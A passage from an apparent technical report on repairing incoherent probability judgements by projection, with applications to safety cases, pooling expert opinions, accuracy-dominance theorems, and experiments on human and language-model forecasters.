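If a stated probability is exactly 0 or 1, changing it at all makes binary KL infinite. If the assessor had given A a probability of 1, binary KL would have left it there and moved both B and C to about 0.82. With A and B at 1 and C at 0, binary KL is infinite for every coherent candidate, so the problem has no meaningful solution. Squared distance and swapped KL both give 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 in that case. An assessor using binary KL should enter 0 or 1 only for claims that must not move.

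In *How to assess coherent beliefs*, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021) avoid infinite penalties by using only bounded scoring rules. Their example gives A a probability of 1/4, B a probability of 1, and "A and B" a probability of 1/2, which is incoherent because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Minimizing squared distance moves A and "A and B" to 3/8 and leaves B at 1. Petturiti and Vantaggi stress that the correction depends on the scoring rule, but the choice hardly matters here, since binary KL would move both to about 0.37.

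### When the nearest point is not unique

The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, does not give a unique answer. In the running example, every way of dividing the 0.15 among the three claims gives the same total change, so C can end up anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85. The uniqueness proof fails because absolute value is convex but not strictly convex, so the point halfway between two solutions is the same distance from the original numbers as they are.

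Software will still return an answer. The simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of solutions. Here, it changes one claim's probability by the full 0.15 and leaves the other two alone. Which claim it changes depends on details of the program.

Minimising the largest gap can also leave some numbers undetermined. It determines A, B and C, because each must move by exactly 0.05 to keep the largest gap at 0.05. But if the form also contained an unrelated claim D at 0.60, any value of D from 0.55 to 0.65 would give the same largest gap, so a program could change D for no reason.

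### Equations without bounds

Projection must keep every probability between 0 and 1 as well as enforce the equations that coherent probabilities satisfy. A common mistake is to enforce only the equations. Suppose exactly one of three explanations for a failed test is correct, and an assessor gives them probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. Coherent probabilities for the three explanations must sum to 1. Projecting with only this constraint subtracts 1/3 from each number and gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which includes a negative probability.

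The correct projection is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Resetting only the negative number to zero would leave a total of 4/3 instead of 1. A preprint of *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) mistakenly gave the equal-shift formula for any number of exclusive and exhaustive claims, and the published version corrected it.

Searching over the worlds' shares of probability instead of the claims' probabilities reliably avoids the problem. Hess and Levine start with equal shares and adjust them by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that reduce the distance from the original judgements. The shares stay non-negative and add up to 1, so every candidate is coherent. As with the coherence test, large sets of linked claims need methods that avoid listing every world.

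The equal-shift rule always gives valid probabilities for a single deductive step. The excess is never larger than the probability of any subclaim or the doubt about the parent, so sharing it equally among the claims cannot push a subclaim below 0 or the parent above 1.

Even when the bounds are in place, squared distance can reduce a small probability to zero. Hess and Levine give an example in which exactly one of three events will occur, and their stated probabilities are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. The repairs, with the squared-distance row calculated here, are very different:

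| Distance | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated numbers) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Squared | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| Binary KL | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Swapped KL | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Projection with squared distance reduces an event's stated probability of 10% to zero. If the events were the possible causes of an accident, this would rule out one of them without any evidence against it. The logarithmic distances keep the event possible, although binary KL cuts its probability to a tenth of the stated value. Binary KL also stays much closer to the 0.99, because even a small move away from near-certainty adds a lot to the distance.

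### Several judgements of one claim

Projection can also combine judgements from several people. If three reviewers give different probabilities for the same claim, their list of probabilities is incoherent because one claim cannot have three different probabilities. A coherent list would have the same number three times. Projection finds the coherent list nearest to the reviewers' list, and the repeated number is their combined probability.

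With binary KL, the differences between the log-odds of q and the log-odds of each stated probability must add up to zero, so the log-odds of q is the average of the reviewers' log-odds. With swapped KL, the differences q − p must add up to zero, so q is the ordinary average of the probabilities. Squared distance also gives the ordinary average. In Hess and Levine's example, judgements of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 combine to 0.27 with binary KL and 0.30 with swapped KL.

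Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give more different results when one reviewer is nearly certain. If one reviewer gives a claim 0.70 and another gives it 0.99, averaging the probabilities gives 0.845 and averaging the log-odds gives about 0.94. The combined doubt is 0.155 with the first method and about 0.06 with the second. Averaging log-odds makes sense if the confident reviewer has strong evidence, but it also gives an overconfident reviewer a lot of influence.

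### The coherent approximation principle

Psychologists and computer scientists developed projection as a way to use human judgement. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but an optimisation procedure found coherent probabilities close to them.

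In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi consider panels of experts. Their coherent approximation principle puts all the experts' judgements into one list and finds the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from that list. The experts can judge different claims, and no expert's judgements have to be coherent.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, explain why simple averaging is not enough for such panels. If every expert is coherent and they all judge the same claims, the average is coherent too, and it is also the answer that the principle gives. The average can fail if an expert is incoherent or if experts skip some of the claims. In one of the paper's examples, each of three coherent judges leaves out one claim:

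| Claim | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Y | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| X and Y | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The average for "X and Y" is higher than the average for Y, but "X and Y" cannot be more probable than Y. Because two judges rated each claim, minimizing squared distance moves the two conflicting averages by the same amount, and they meet at 0.15.

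An analyst could avoid the conflict by asking only about logically unrelated claims. Predd and colleagues object that this discards information, because an expert may know more about how two events are connected than about either event alone. In a safety case, it would also mean never asking the expert to judge the top claim directly.

The principle fits a safety team whose members each judge the claims they know best. But how to pool opinions about different claims is still contested. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that the few existing proposals all have undesirable features.

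A weakness of summing distance claim by claim is that the result depends on which questions the form uses to record a person's opinion. Suppose the form in the running example also asked for the probability that C is false, and the assessor consistently answered 0.30. That answer adds no information, but any change to C now counts twice. Minimising squared distance would then give A 0.89, B 0.84 and C 0.73 instead of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75.

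Hess and Levine propose a way to stop experts on a panel from gaining influence by restating their opinions, provided each expert is individually coherent. For each expert, they work out which other claims have probabilities that follow from the stated ones, then average the penalties over a standard set of those claims. This doesn't cover a single assessor whose own numbers conflict, so a developer should at least check the form for duplicate claims.

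### Repairing before or after pooling

A team whose members have incoherent probabilities can repair each person's numbers and then combine them, or combine the numbers and then repair the result. Pettigrew (2017) investigates when the order matters. In his example, Amira gives a probability of 0.5 to the next flu pandemic occurring in 2019 and 0.1 to it not occurring then. Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6, so neither person's numbers add up to 1.

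Pettigrew considers two ways to combine opinions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Geometric pooling raises each person's probability to the power of their weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. He also considers two repairs. Minimising squared distance adds the same amount to both numbers, so Amira's become 0.7 and 0.3. Minimising the generalised KL divergence, which omits the binary version's separate terms for a claim being false, divides each number by their total when the claims are exclusive and exhaustive, so Amira's become 0.83 and 0.17.

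With a weight of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito, the probability of a pandemic in 2019 comes out as follows:

| Pooling | Repair | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Generalised KL | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric | Squared | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| Geometric | Generalised KL | 0.496 | 0.496 |

For a claim and its negation, pooling and repairing give the same result in either order if linear pooling is paired with squared distance, or geometric pooling with generalised KL. Pettigrew proves that these are the only such pairings within the additive Bregman divergences, a broad family that contains both distances. The result assumes that the divergence runs from the coherent candidate to the stated numbers, as in f(q, p) above. An argument for one pooling method therefore also supports the matching repair for anyone who thinks the order shouldn't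 matter.

With three or more exclusive claims, linear pooling and squared-distance repair can give different results depending on which is done first, because probabilities cannot go below zero. Suppose one person assigns probabilities (1, 1, 0) to three such claims and another assigns (0, 0, 1), with equal weights. Repairing first changes the first person's numbers to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the average is then (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Pooling first gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which the repair reduces to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With geometric pooling and generalised KL, the order still does not matter for larger sets of exclusive claims. But the claims in a safety case overlap, and it is unclear how geometric pooling should rescale probabilities that are not supposed to add up to 1.

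The order of pooling and repairing also matters for a deductive step. Suppose one reviewer gives the running example's 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and a second gives A 0.85, B 0.80 and C 0.80, which is coherent. Their average is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75, which is already coherent, so pooling first leaves nothing to repair. Repairing the first reviewer's numbers before averaging gives 0.875, 0.825 and 0.775. If everybody judges the same claims, the coherent approximation principle always gives the same result as pooling first, because the coherent set of numbers with the smallest total squared distance from several assessments is the one nearest their average.

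Neither order is clearly more accurate, but pooling first can hide a conflict. In this example, the second reviewer's numbers offset the first reviewer's error just enough to make the average coherent, so someone who saw only the average would not know about the error. It seems wise to test each person's numbers before pooling them, whether the team makes the repair before or after pooling.

### Whether the choice of distance is arbitrary

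Jones, Saligrama and Mitter, in *Probabilistic Belief Revision with Structural Constraints*, object that projection relies on "arbitrary scoring functions" to define the right answer. This objection has some force because different distances give different results. If a developer required the top claim to reach 0.76, the running example would fail with squared distance and pass with either logarithmic distance.

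The main reply is that each distance reflects a view of how the stated numbers went wrong or what the repair is for. Squared distance suits an assessor whose errors are equally large across the scale. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note that minimising it gives the most likely coherent probabilities if each stated number is a coherent probability plus independent random noise of the same size. They add that Lindley and colleagues had earlier used a more general model of this kind to reconcile one person's judgements. The assumption of equally large errors is hard to accept near 0 and 1, where there is less room for error on one side than on the other.

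Swapped KL suits numbers that come from counting. Hess and Levine imagine that each expert watches independent trials of one event and reports how often it occurred. If the experts saw equal numbers of trials, the coherent probabilities that make their reports most likely are those nearest by swapped KL. In the running example, the experts could have seen A occur in 19 of 20 trials, B in 18 and C in 14. Hess and Levine recommend this distance for combining independent sources of information.

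They recommend binary KL for someone who has to submit several forecasts based on possibly incoherent beliefs and expects a logarithmic score. Under that score, the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to something that happens approaches zero. The score may suit a developer who considers misplaced near-certainty the worst kind of error.

These interpretations make the choice open to argument, but they don't settle it for a safety case. Most claims in a safety case are about single events with no series of trials to draw on, and nobody has measured how an expert's errors on such claims vary along the probability scale.

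Jones and colleagues prefer to use the evidence behind the numbers. In their example, a company runs two systems that monitor its network for attacks. One detects everything the other does and more, yet it reports an attack probability of 0.05 while the narrower system reports 0.10. Minimising squared distance would set both to 0.075. Jones and colleagues instead use the traffic the systems observed to weight each possible world according to how likely the observations are to be heading towards it in the long run.

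Their method uses information that projection ignores, but like projection it depends on a choice of assumptions, because it treats all the processes that could have generated the data as equally likely at the outset. It also needs a model of how probable each observation is if a claim is true and if it is false, and few claims in a safety case come with one. Without such a model, a developer can calculate the repair with all three distances and report the range, which for C in the running example is 0.75 to 0.78. All three distances would then give the same decision at a threshold of 0.70 or 0.80, but the developer would have to justify choosing one of them if the threshold were 0.76.

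## What the accuracy guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Projection gives an assessor new numbers close to the old ones, but closeness alone doesn't make them better. The best-known argument that they are better is an accuracy theorem, which shows that the repaired list has a lower total penalty than the stated one, whatever turns out to be true. The penalty for an individual claim can still rise, and a decision may depend on that claim.

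### The dominance theorem

Choose a proper scoring rule and add up the penalties for all the claims in an assessment. One assessment dominates another if its total is lower in every world. For every continuous proper scoring rule, Predd and colleagues proved that:

- for every incoherent assessment, a coherent assessment exists that dominates it
- for every coherent assessment, no other assessment does at least as well in every world.

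Projection produces a dominating assessment if the distance matches the scoring rule. Squared distance, for example, matches the Brier score, and binary KL matches the logarithmic score. In Hess and Levine's statement of the theorem, the repair lowers the total penalty in every world by at least the distance between the stated and repaired numbers.

De Finetti proved the result for squared penalties. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley extended it to a broad class of scores, but he showed only that undominated numbers become coherent after a mathematical transformation. Joyce points out in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) that the transformation leaves the numbers unchanged if the score is proper.

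The theorem fails for some improper scores. Joyce gives the example of a fair die and a penalty equal to the absolute error. Assigning 1/6 to each face gives a total penalty of 10/6, whichever face comes up. Assigning 0 to every face is incoherent, because one face must come up, but it gives a total penalty of only 1. A forecaster scored this way would do better by replacing the correct probabilities with incoherent ones.

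### Why the nearest point scores better

For squared distance, the proof uses only school geometry. Let p be the stated assessment, q its projection and w any world, all written as vectors. The total Brier penalty for p in w is the squared distance |p − w|².

Because the coherent set is convex, the straight line from q to w lies entirely inside it. If the angle at q between the directions to p and w were less than 90 degrees, a short step from q towards w would reach a coherent point closer to p. That is impossible, because q is the closest. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, which in symbols means

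(p − q) · (w − q) ≤ 0

Expanding the squared distance from p to w then gives

|p − w|² = |p − q|² + |q − w|² − 2(p − q) · (w − q) ≥ |p − q|² + |q − w|²

The penalty for q is therefore lower than the penalty for p by at least |p − q|². This holds in every world, because every world is a corner of the coherent set.

In the running example, projection changes each of the three numbers by 0.05, so the guaranteed improvement is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075. The total Brier penalties are:

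| True claims | Stated (0.95, 0.90, 0.70) | Repaired (0.90, 0.85, 0.75) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.1025 | 0.0950 | 0.0075 |
| A and C | 0.9025 | 0.7950 | 0.1075 |
| A only | 1.3025 | 1.2950 | 0.0075 |
| B and C | 1.0025 | 0.8950 | 0.1075 |
| B only | 1.4025 | 1.3950 | 0.0075 |
| C only | 1.8025 | 1.5950 | 0.2075 |
| None | 2.2025 | 2.0950 | 0.1075 |

The improvement is smallest in the three worlds where the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

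For other scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Let φ(x) be minus the penalty that a forecaster expects if they believe x and state x. The divergence from y to x is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at x:

d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

For the Brier score, φ(x) is x² − x, and the divergence is (y − x)². In any world, the total penalty equals the total divergence from the world to the assessment, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the assessment. The divergence also satisfies the inequality from the proof, so the rest of the argument still applies.

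The guarantee applies only to the matching score. The next table compares two repairs of the running example on both scores:

| Numbers | Brier, all true | Brier, only A true | Logarithmic, all true | Logarithmic, only A true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.103 | 1.303 | 0.513 | 3.558 |
| Squared-distance repair | 0.095 | 1.295 | 0.556 | 3.389 |
| Binary KL repair | 0.075 | 1.346 | 0.481 | 3.526 |

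The squared-distance repair has a worse logarithmic score than the stated numbers if all three claims are true, and the binary KL repair has a worse Brier score than the stated numbers if only A is true. Swapped KL matches no proper scoring rule, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its repair of this example still happens to improve the logarithmic score in every world.

### How a single claim can get worse

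The theorem guarantees an improvement in the total Brier penalty, but not in the penalty for each claim. Raising C's probability from 0.70 to 0.75 cuts its penalty from 0.09 to 0.0625 if C is true, but increases it from 0.49 to 0.5625 if C is false. When only A is true, the total still improves slightly because B is also false and its probability has fallen. B's penalty drops by 0.0875, while C's rises by 0.0725 and A's by 0.0075.

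No method of repair can guarantee better accuracy for a single claim that could turn out either true or false. Any probability for such a claim is coherent when considered alone, so by the second part of the theorem, no other number does at least as well in both cases.

Projection can still be likely to improve accuracy. Moving C from 0.70 to 0.75 lowers its expected Brier penalty if the evidence supports a probability above 0.725, the midpoint. But projection uses only the stated numbers and the logic of the argument, so it cannot show whether the evidence supports a probability that high.

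This limit matters when a decision depends on one claim. If a developer releases a system whenever C is probable enough, only C's probability affects the decision, and a better score for B does not compensate for releasing an unsafe system. A single deductive step produces a conflict only when the parent claim's probability is too low given those of its subclaims, so projection with any of the three distances raises the parent claim's probability. If the parent claim is false, this makes its probability less accurate.

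### The philosophical argument from accuracy

Philosophers have used dominance theorems to argue that rational degrees of belief must be coherent. Joyce proposed an argument of this kind in 1998 and revised it in 2009. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the general pattern, which combines conditions on how to measure the value of a set of beliefs with a rule from decision theory. Under that rule, one should not choose an option if another is better in every possible state of the world. Incoherent beliefs break the rule because a coherent alternative is more accurate whatever happens.

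The accuracy argument involves no money, so it avoids the disputes about betting prices that the Dutch book argument raises. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it applies to a language model's degrees of belief as it does to a person's, provided the model aims at true beliefs.

The argument depends on three premises that the theorem doesn't establish: that accuracy is the right aim, that the score combines the claims in the right way, and that being dominated is a defect. Using the theorem to justify a repair also requires a reason to adopt one particular set of new numbers, beyond the reason to abandon the stated ones.

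### Accuracy and evidence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* notes that many epistemologists are drawn to the idea that rules for forming beliefs are justified by the accurate beliefs they produce. But a belief can fit the evidence and still be false. Meacham's *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?* discusses a 2012 objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson: if accuracy is all that matters, it is unclear why anyone should also care about matching their evidence.

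The running example shows how the two aims can conflict. Any two of its stated probabilities are coherent together, so by the second part of the theorem, changing only those two cannot lower their combined penalty in every world. An assessment that dominates the stated one must therefore change all three numbers. Suppose that A's probability of 0.95 is a chance established by extensive testing, while the other two numbers are rough guesses. The evidence then favours keeping A's probability at 0.95, but every dominating assessment changes it.

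Richard Pettigrew and Joyce have replied that concern for accuracy can also explain why people should follow their evidence. Pettigrew argues for matching known chances by comparing expected accuracy under each chance distribution that might be the real one, instead of accuracy in every world. In the example, an assessor could hold A at 0.95 and project the other two numbers, which gives 0.825 for B and 0.775 for C. If only B is true, this increases the total Brier penalty from 1.40 to 1.53, so the new assessment doesn't dominate the stated one in the original sense. But if the chance of A is 0.95, the projection lowers the expected penalty by at least 0.011, whatever the chances of B and C.

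Meacham doubts that this reply explains evidence in terms of accuracy alone, because Pettigrew's rule for comparing options already refers to the assessor's evidence. He also argues that the different dominance rules are plausible separately but not together. Each rule forbids an option only if the rival that dominates it is not itself dominated in the same sense. In the example, the ordinary repair scores better than the stated numbers in every world, but it assigns A a probability of 0.90, so its expected score is worse than that of some alternative that respects the known chance. It seems odd to reject the stated numbers because of a rival that the assessor should also reject.

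Even if this dispute isn't settled, it makes sense for an assessor to keep A fixed when the evidence for A is much better than the evidence for B and C. But the repair is then no longer guaranteed to improve accuracy in every world.

### Adding penalties across claims

In the theorem as stated, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for separate claims, which assumes that the accuracy of each can be judged alone. Joyce contrasts this with a holistic view, on which only the whole set of beliefs has a value, and leaves readers to choose between the two.

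The argument for coherence does not depend on additivity. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that dominance results hold under much weaker conditions. Joyce proves a version for sets of claims in which exactly one is true. It requires the score to be finite and continuous, and to improve whenever some numbers move closer to the truth and none moves further away. It also requires that no other assessment score at least as well as a coherent one in every world. Critics could say that this last condition already favours coherence, but Joyce thinks it would be extreme to rule out some coherent beliefs before seeing any evidence.

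For a repair, treating the claims equally is more questionable than adding their errors together. In the running example, an error about C counts exactly as much as an equal error about A. Joyce describes a disagreement about whether practical importance should affect the score. Some philosophers think that being confident in an important truth is "more right" than being equally confident in a trivial one. Others reply that importance affects how much an error matters but not how large it is.

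A developer writing a safety case has good reason to count some errors more heavily than others. Predd and colleagues show that the theorem allows a different proper scoring rule for each claim, so the developer can simply multiply each claim's penalty by a weight. Giving C a greater weight makes the matching projection move C's probability less. The guarantee then covers the weighted total penalty, but C's own penalty can still rise.

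### Which dominating assessment to adopt

Even after the scoring rule is chosen, many alternatives usually dominate an incoherent assessment. In the running example, assigning 0.86 to A, 0.81 to B and 0.79 to C also lowers the Brier total in every world. Dominance gives the assessor a reason to change the stated numbers, but not to prefer 0.75 for C over 0.79.

Projection offers the largest guaranteed improvement of all the rivals. Under any distribution that produces the projected numbers q, replacing p with a rival r lowers the expected penalty by |p − q|² − |r − q|². The improvement in the worst world cannot exceed this average, so no rival can guarantee more than |p − q|², and only q guarantees that much. This is a reason for a cautious assessor to choose q, but the guarantee in the example is only 0.0075. An assessor with evidence that C's probability should be close to 0.79 would probably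 do better to use that evidence.

The choice is harder if more than one score is reasonable. Joyce discusses Aaron Bronfman's objection that each reasonable score might favour a different coherent assessment, with no single one better than the incoherent assessment on every score. This happens in the running example, where no coherent assessment beats the stated numbers in every world on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Joyce compares this to having two theories of well-being. One implies that people in Boston would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy, another Australian town, and the other implies the reverse. Both imply that a Bostonian would be better off somewhere in Australia, but they give no agreed reason to move to either place.

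Joyce answers that the objection fails if one score is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. He favours the Brier score for judging pure accuracy. Its penalty for holding one probability distribution when another is right stays the same if the two are swapped. The score can also be split into a measure of calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of true claims) and a measure of how well those probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

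But philosophers have not agreed on a single score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew give conditions that only the Brier score meets, while Williams and Pettigrew give conditions that allow every additive, continuous and strictly proper score. Meacham reports that by 2016 Joyce himself thought several scores were good enough. This disagreement seems to revive Bronfman's objection, at least against adopting a particular repair.

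Joyce treats scores as tools for evaluating opinions, and he did not intend his argument to justify a repair procedure. He says that criticising someone's beliefs for a poor score does not imply that they should take any particular action. An assessor who learns that their probabilities are incoherent could reasonably re-examine the evidence before projecting them.

### Projecting language models

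Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) apply the same geometry to language models in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, but they define coherence differently from de Finetti. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. A model can meet this standard and still assign A, B and C probabilities that no distribution could produce.

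The projection method replaces a model with the nearest coherent one, where the distance is a Bregman divergence averaged over prompts. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one wording of a question and 0.5 for another, and users choose the two wordings equally often. Projection with squared distance changes both to 0.7. If the right probability is 0.8 for both, the average squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

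Mohri and colleagues prove that projection never increases the divergence from an ideal model if that model lies in the set they project onto. The proof uses the same inequality as the dominance theorem, with the ideal model in place of a world. But the condition that the ideal model lies in the set is an assumption about the prompts. If the two wordings actually mean different things, and the correct probabilities are the model's original 0.9 and 0.5, projection introduces an error.

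A further theorem covers ideal models that are only close to the coherent set. With squared distance, projection is certain to help if the ideal model's squared distance from the set is less than a quarter of the original model's. In the example, the guarantee applies if the right answers for the two wordings differ by less than 0.2, half of the original gap of 0.4.

Using several divergences at once does not make the guarantee safer. Mohri and colleagues consider choosing the coherent model that minimises the largest of several divergences from the original. They construct a case in which, by one of those divergences, the chosen model is further from a coherent ideal than the original was.

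In de Finetti's setting, the guarantee requires the actual world to be on the list. It appears to need no other assumption about an ideal, because every listed world belongs to the coherent set. If the implication in the running example is wrong, A and B could be true while C is false. In a safety case, this would mean that every subclaim holds but the system is unsafe. Projection would then have moved all three numbers away from the truth, and the total Brier penalty would rise from 0.5025 to 0.595.

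## Whether repaired judgements have proved more accurate

The dominance theorem guarantees that a matching projection lowers the total penalty, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny, as with the 0.0075 in the running example. Experiments can show how large the gain usually is, and whether repair also improves measures the theorem doesn't cover, such as the accuracy of a single answer. The results are mostly favourable for people but much weaker for language models.

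### Experiments with individual judges

In *Probability bootstrapping*, Osherson, Shafir and colleagues (1997) fitted a probability distribution to the judgements of people who knew a subject but gave incoherent numbers. In two subject areas, the fitted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than the original judgements were. In the later study of students' weather forecasts by Osherson and colleagues, the coherent forecasts were reliably more accurate than the students' own, as measured by a quadratic score.

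The dominance theorem helps explain both results. Its inequality holds for any coherent target, and frequencies counted in a single set of records are coherent because they are averages over worlds that actually occurred. Projection with squared distance therefore always moves an incoherent list closer to those frequencies, just as it always improves the total Brier score. A repair that used some other distance could fail either test. If an experiment uses squared distance for both the repair and the score, only the size of the gain is in question.

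### Coherence and averaging in five panels

Predd and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy from repair for five panels with 160 members in total. Business students forecast stocks, other students forecast economic indicators, two groups of basketball fans each forecast one Houston Rockets game, and Houston homeowners forecast local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events. Ten were simple, and the other 24 joined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes negating the second.

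The algorithm repaired forecasts in small groups, each containing a complex event and its two parts. It projected each group in turn using squared distance, and settled within ten passes through the list. This method does not guarantee full coherence, but it lost little accuracy. When it repaired each business student's forecasts separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, against 0.272 for the exact projection. Combining the students' 1,598 forecasts took about ten seconds, compared with hours for an earlier method.

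The table gives the average Brier score per forecast, where lower is better:

| Panel | People | Stated | Each person repaired | Answers averaged by event | Whole panel repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
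| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately isolates the effect of coherence, because nobody's answers affect anyone else's. It reduced the score by 9% to 19%. Averaging the answers to identical questions, with no repair, reduced the score by 7% to 26%, and by more than individual repair did in four of the five panels. Repairing the whole panel at once combines the effects of coherence and averaging. Compared with averaging alone, it reduced the score by a further 3% to 7% in four panels and by 14% in the stock panel.

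The stock panel probably differs because its members seldom judged the same complex event. Its 30 simple events could form up to 2,610 complex ones, but the 47 students made only 1,128 complex forecasts. The other panels had 10 simple events, which allow 270 complex ones. Averaging could therefore do little to improve the stock forecasts, while projection could still use the logical links between different events. A safety team whose members each judge the claims they know best is more like the stock panel than the other panels.

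Before repair, the stock and homeowner panels' forecasts were less accurate than answering 0.5 to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Individual repair made them more accurate, but their scores were still worse than 0.25.

Predd and colleagues also measured slope, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. Individual repair raised the slope in all five panels, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. Because no theorem guarantees this increase, it is stronger evidence for repair than the Brier scores. One likely reason for the increase is that people often overrate conjunctions, which are false more often than their parts, and projection lowers the probability of a conjunction rated above one of its parts.

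Repairing the whole panel gave a lower, and therefore worse, slope than repairing individuals in four of the five panels. For economic indicators, it gave a slope of 0.153, the same as the stated forecasts. By contrast, Osherson and Vardi had found in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* that repairing the whole panel was better on this measure too.

### Repairing language-model forecasts

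Software can repair a language model's forecasts automatically, because the model can generate the related questions itself. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system that takes a forecasting question, writes logically related ones, such as its negation or a paraphrase, and asks the model each question separately. The system then finds the prices at which a trader could make the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers. The trader's price for the original question becomes the new forecast. Because the market pays out according to the logarithmic score, these prices are the same as the binary KL projection.

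Repairing the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made them more consistent on the relation used for the repair, and repeating the repair up to four times increased the effect. But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other relations.

The dominance theorem does not rule this out, because it covers the total penalty for the group of questions, while the system keeps only one answer. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.80 and its negation 0.40, which implies 0.60 for the event. Repair with binary KL averages the log-odds of 0.80 and 0.60, which gives a probability of about 0.71. If the event happens, the original answer of 0.80 was more accurate. The repaired answer's penalty is never above the average of the two original penalties, but it can be higher than the smaller of the two.

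Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for coherent probabilities inside a language model. They used questions about dice with known answers and paired each event with its complement. Their method compresses the model's internal representation of a question into ten numbers. It is trained so that flipping the sign of the first number turns an event's representation into its complement's, and it treats that number as the event's log-odds.

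They compared several methods on 480 test pairs with Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google:

| Method | Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Separate answers divided by their total | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from internal representations | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Both events in one prompt, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.07 |

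The second and third methods made the probabilities more coherent but not more accurate. Their errors were slightly larger, though the difference could be due to chance. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the recovered probabilities were significantly less accurate than the stated ones, with an error of 0.113 compared with 0.097. The only method that improved accuracy as well as coherence was to ask about both events together and let the model reason first.

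Dividing each probability by their total is a poor way to reduce squared error. Suppose the model gives an event 0.05 and its complement 0.55, when the correct values are 0.30 and 0.70. Division gives 0.08 and 0.92, which increases the total squared error from 0.085 to 0.094. Squared-distance projection adds 0.20 to each number, giving 0.25 and 0.75, and reduces the error to 0.005. For any such pair, projection reduces the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between the pair's sum and 1. Gemma's average gap was 0.137, so projection would have reduced its error to 0.088 or less. This gain is guaranteed but much smaller than the gain from asking a better question.

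Hess and Levine tested projection on a word puzzle with one hidden letter, using two tables of letter frequencies in place of a language model. One table predicts the letter from the two before it and the other from the two after it. For "EM*IL", the most probable letter is E in the first table and A in the second, and merging the probabilities correctly gives A. Across five-letter words, the most probable letter after merging was right about 34% of the time with binary KL and 33% with swapped KL. Each table was already coherent, and the test has no score for either table alone, so it compares two ways of pooling but does not measure what coherence adds.

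### Incoherence as a warning of error

Incoherence may show which forecasts to distrust, even if nobody repairs it. Paleka and colleagues compared a range of 2024 models on ten logical relations. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between a model's overall inconsistency and its Brier score was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how they measured inconsistency. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66.

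Some relations were much more informative than others. The most informative one compares the probability of "A and B" with the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, a test that a model would pass by answering 0.5 to everything, gave correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 on the market questions but −0.36 and −0.13 on the news questions.

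Comparisons between models, and Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, have another weakness. Better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation may not help anyone decide which of a single model's answers to distrust. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) studied this question within each of seven recent models.

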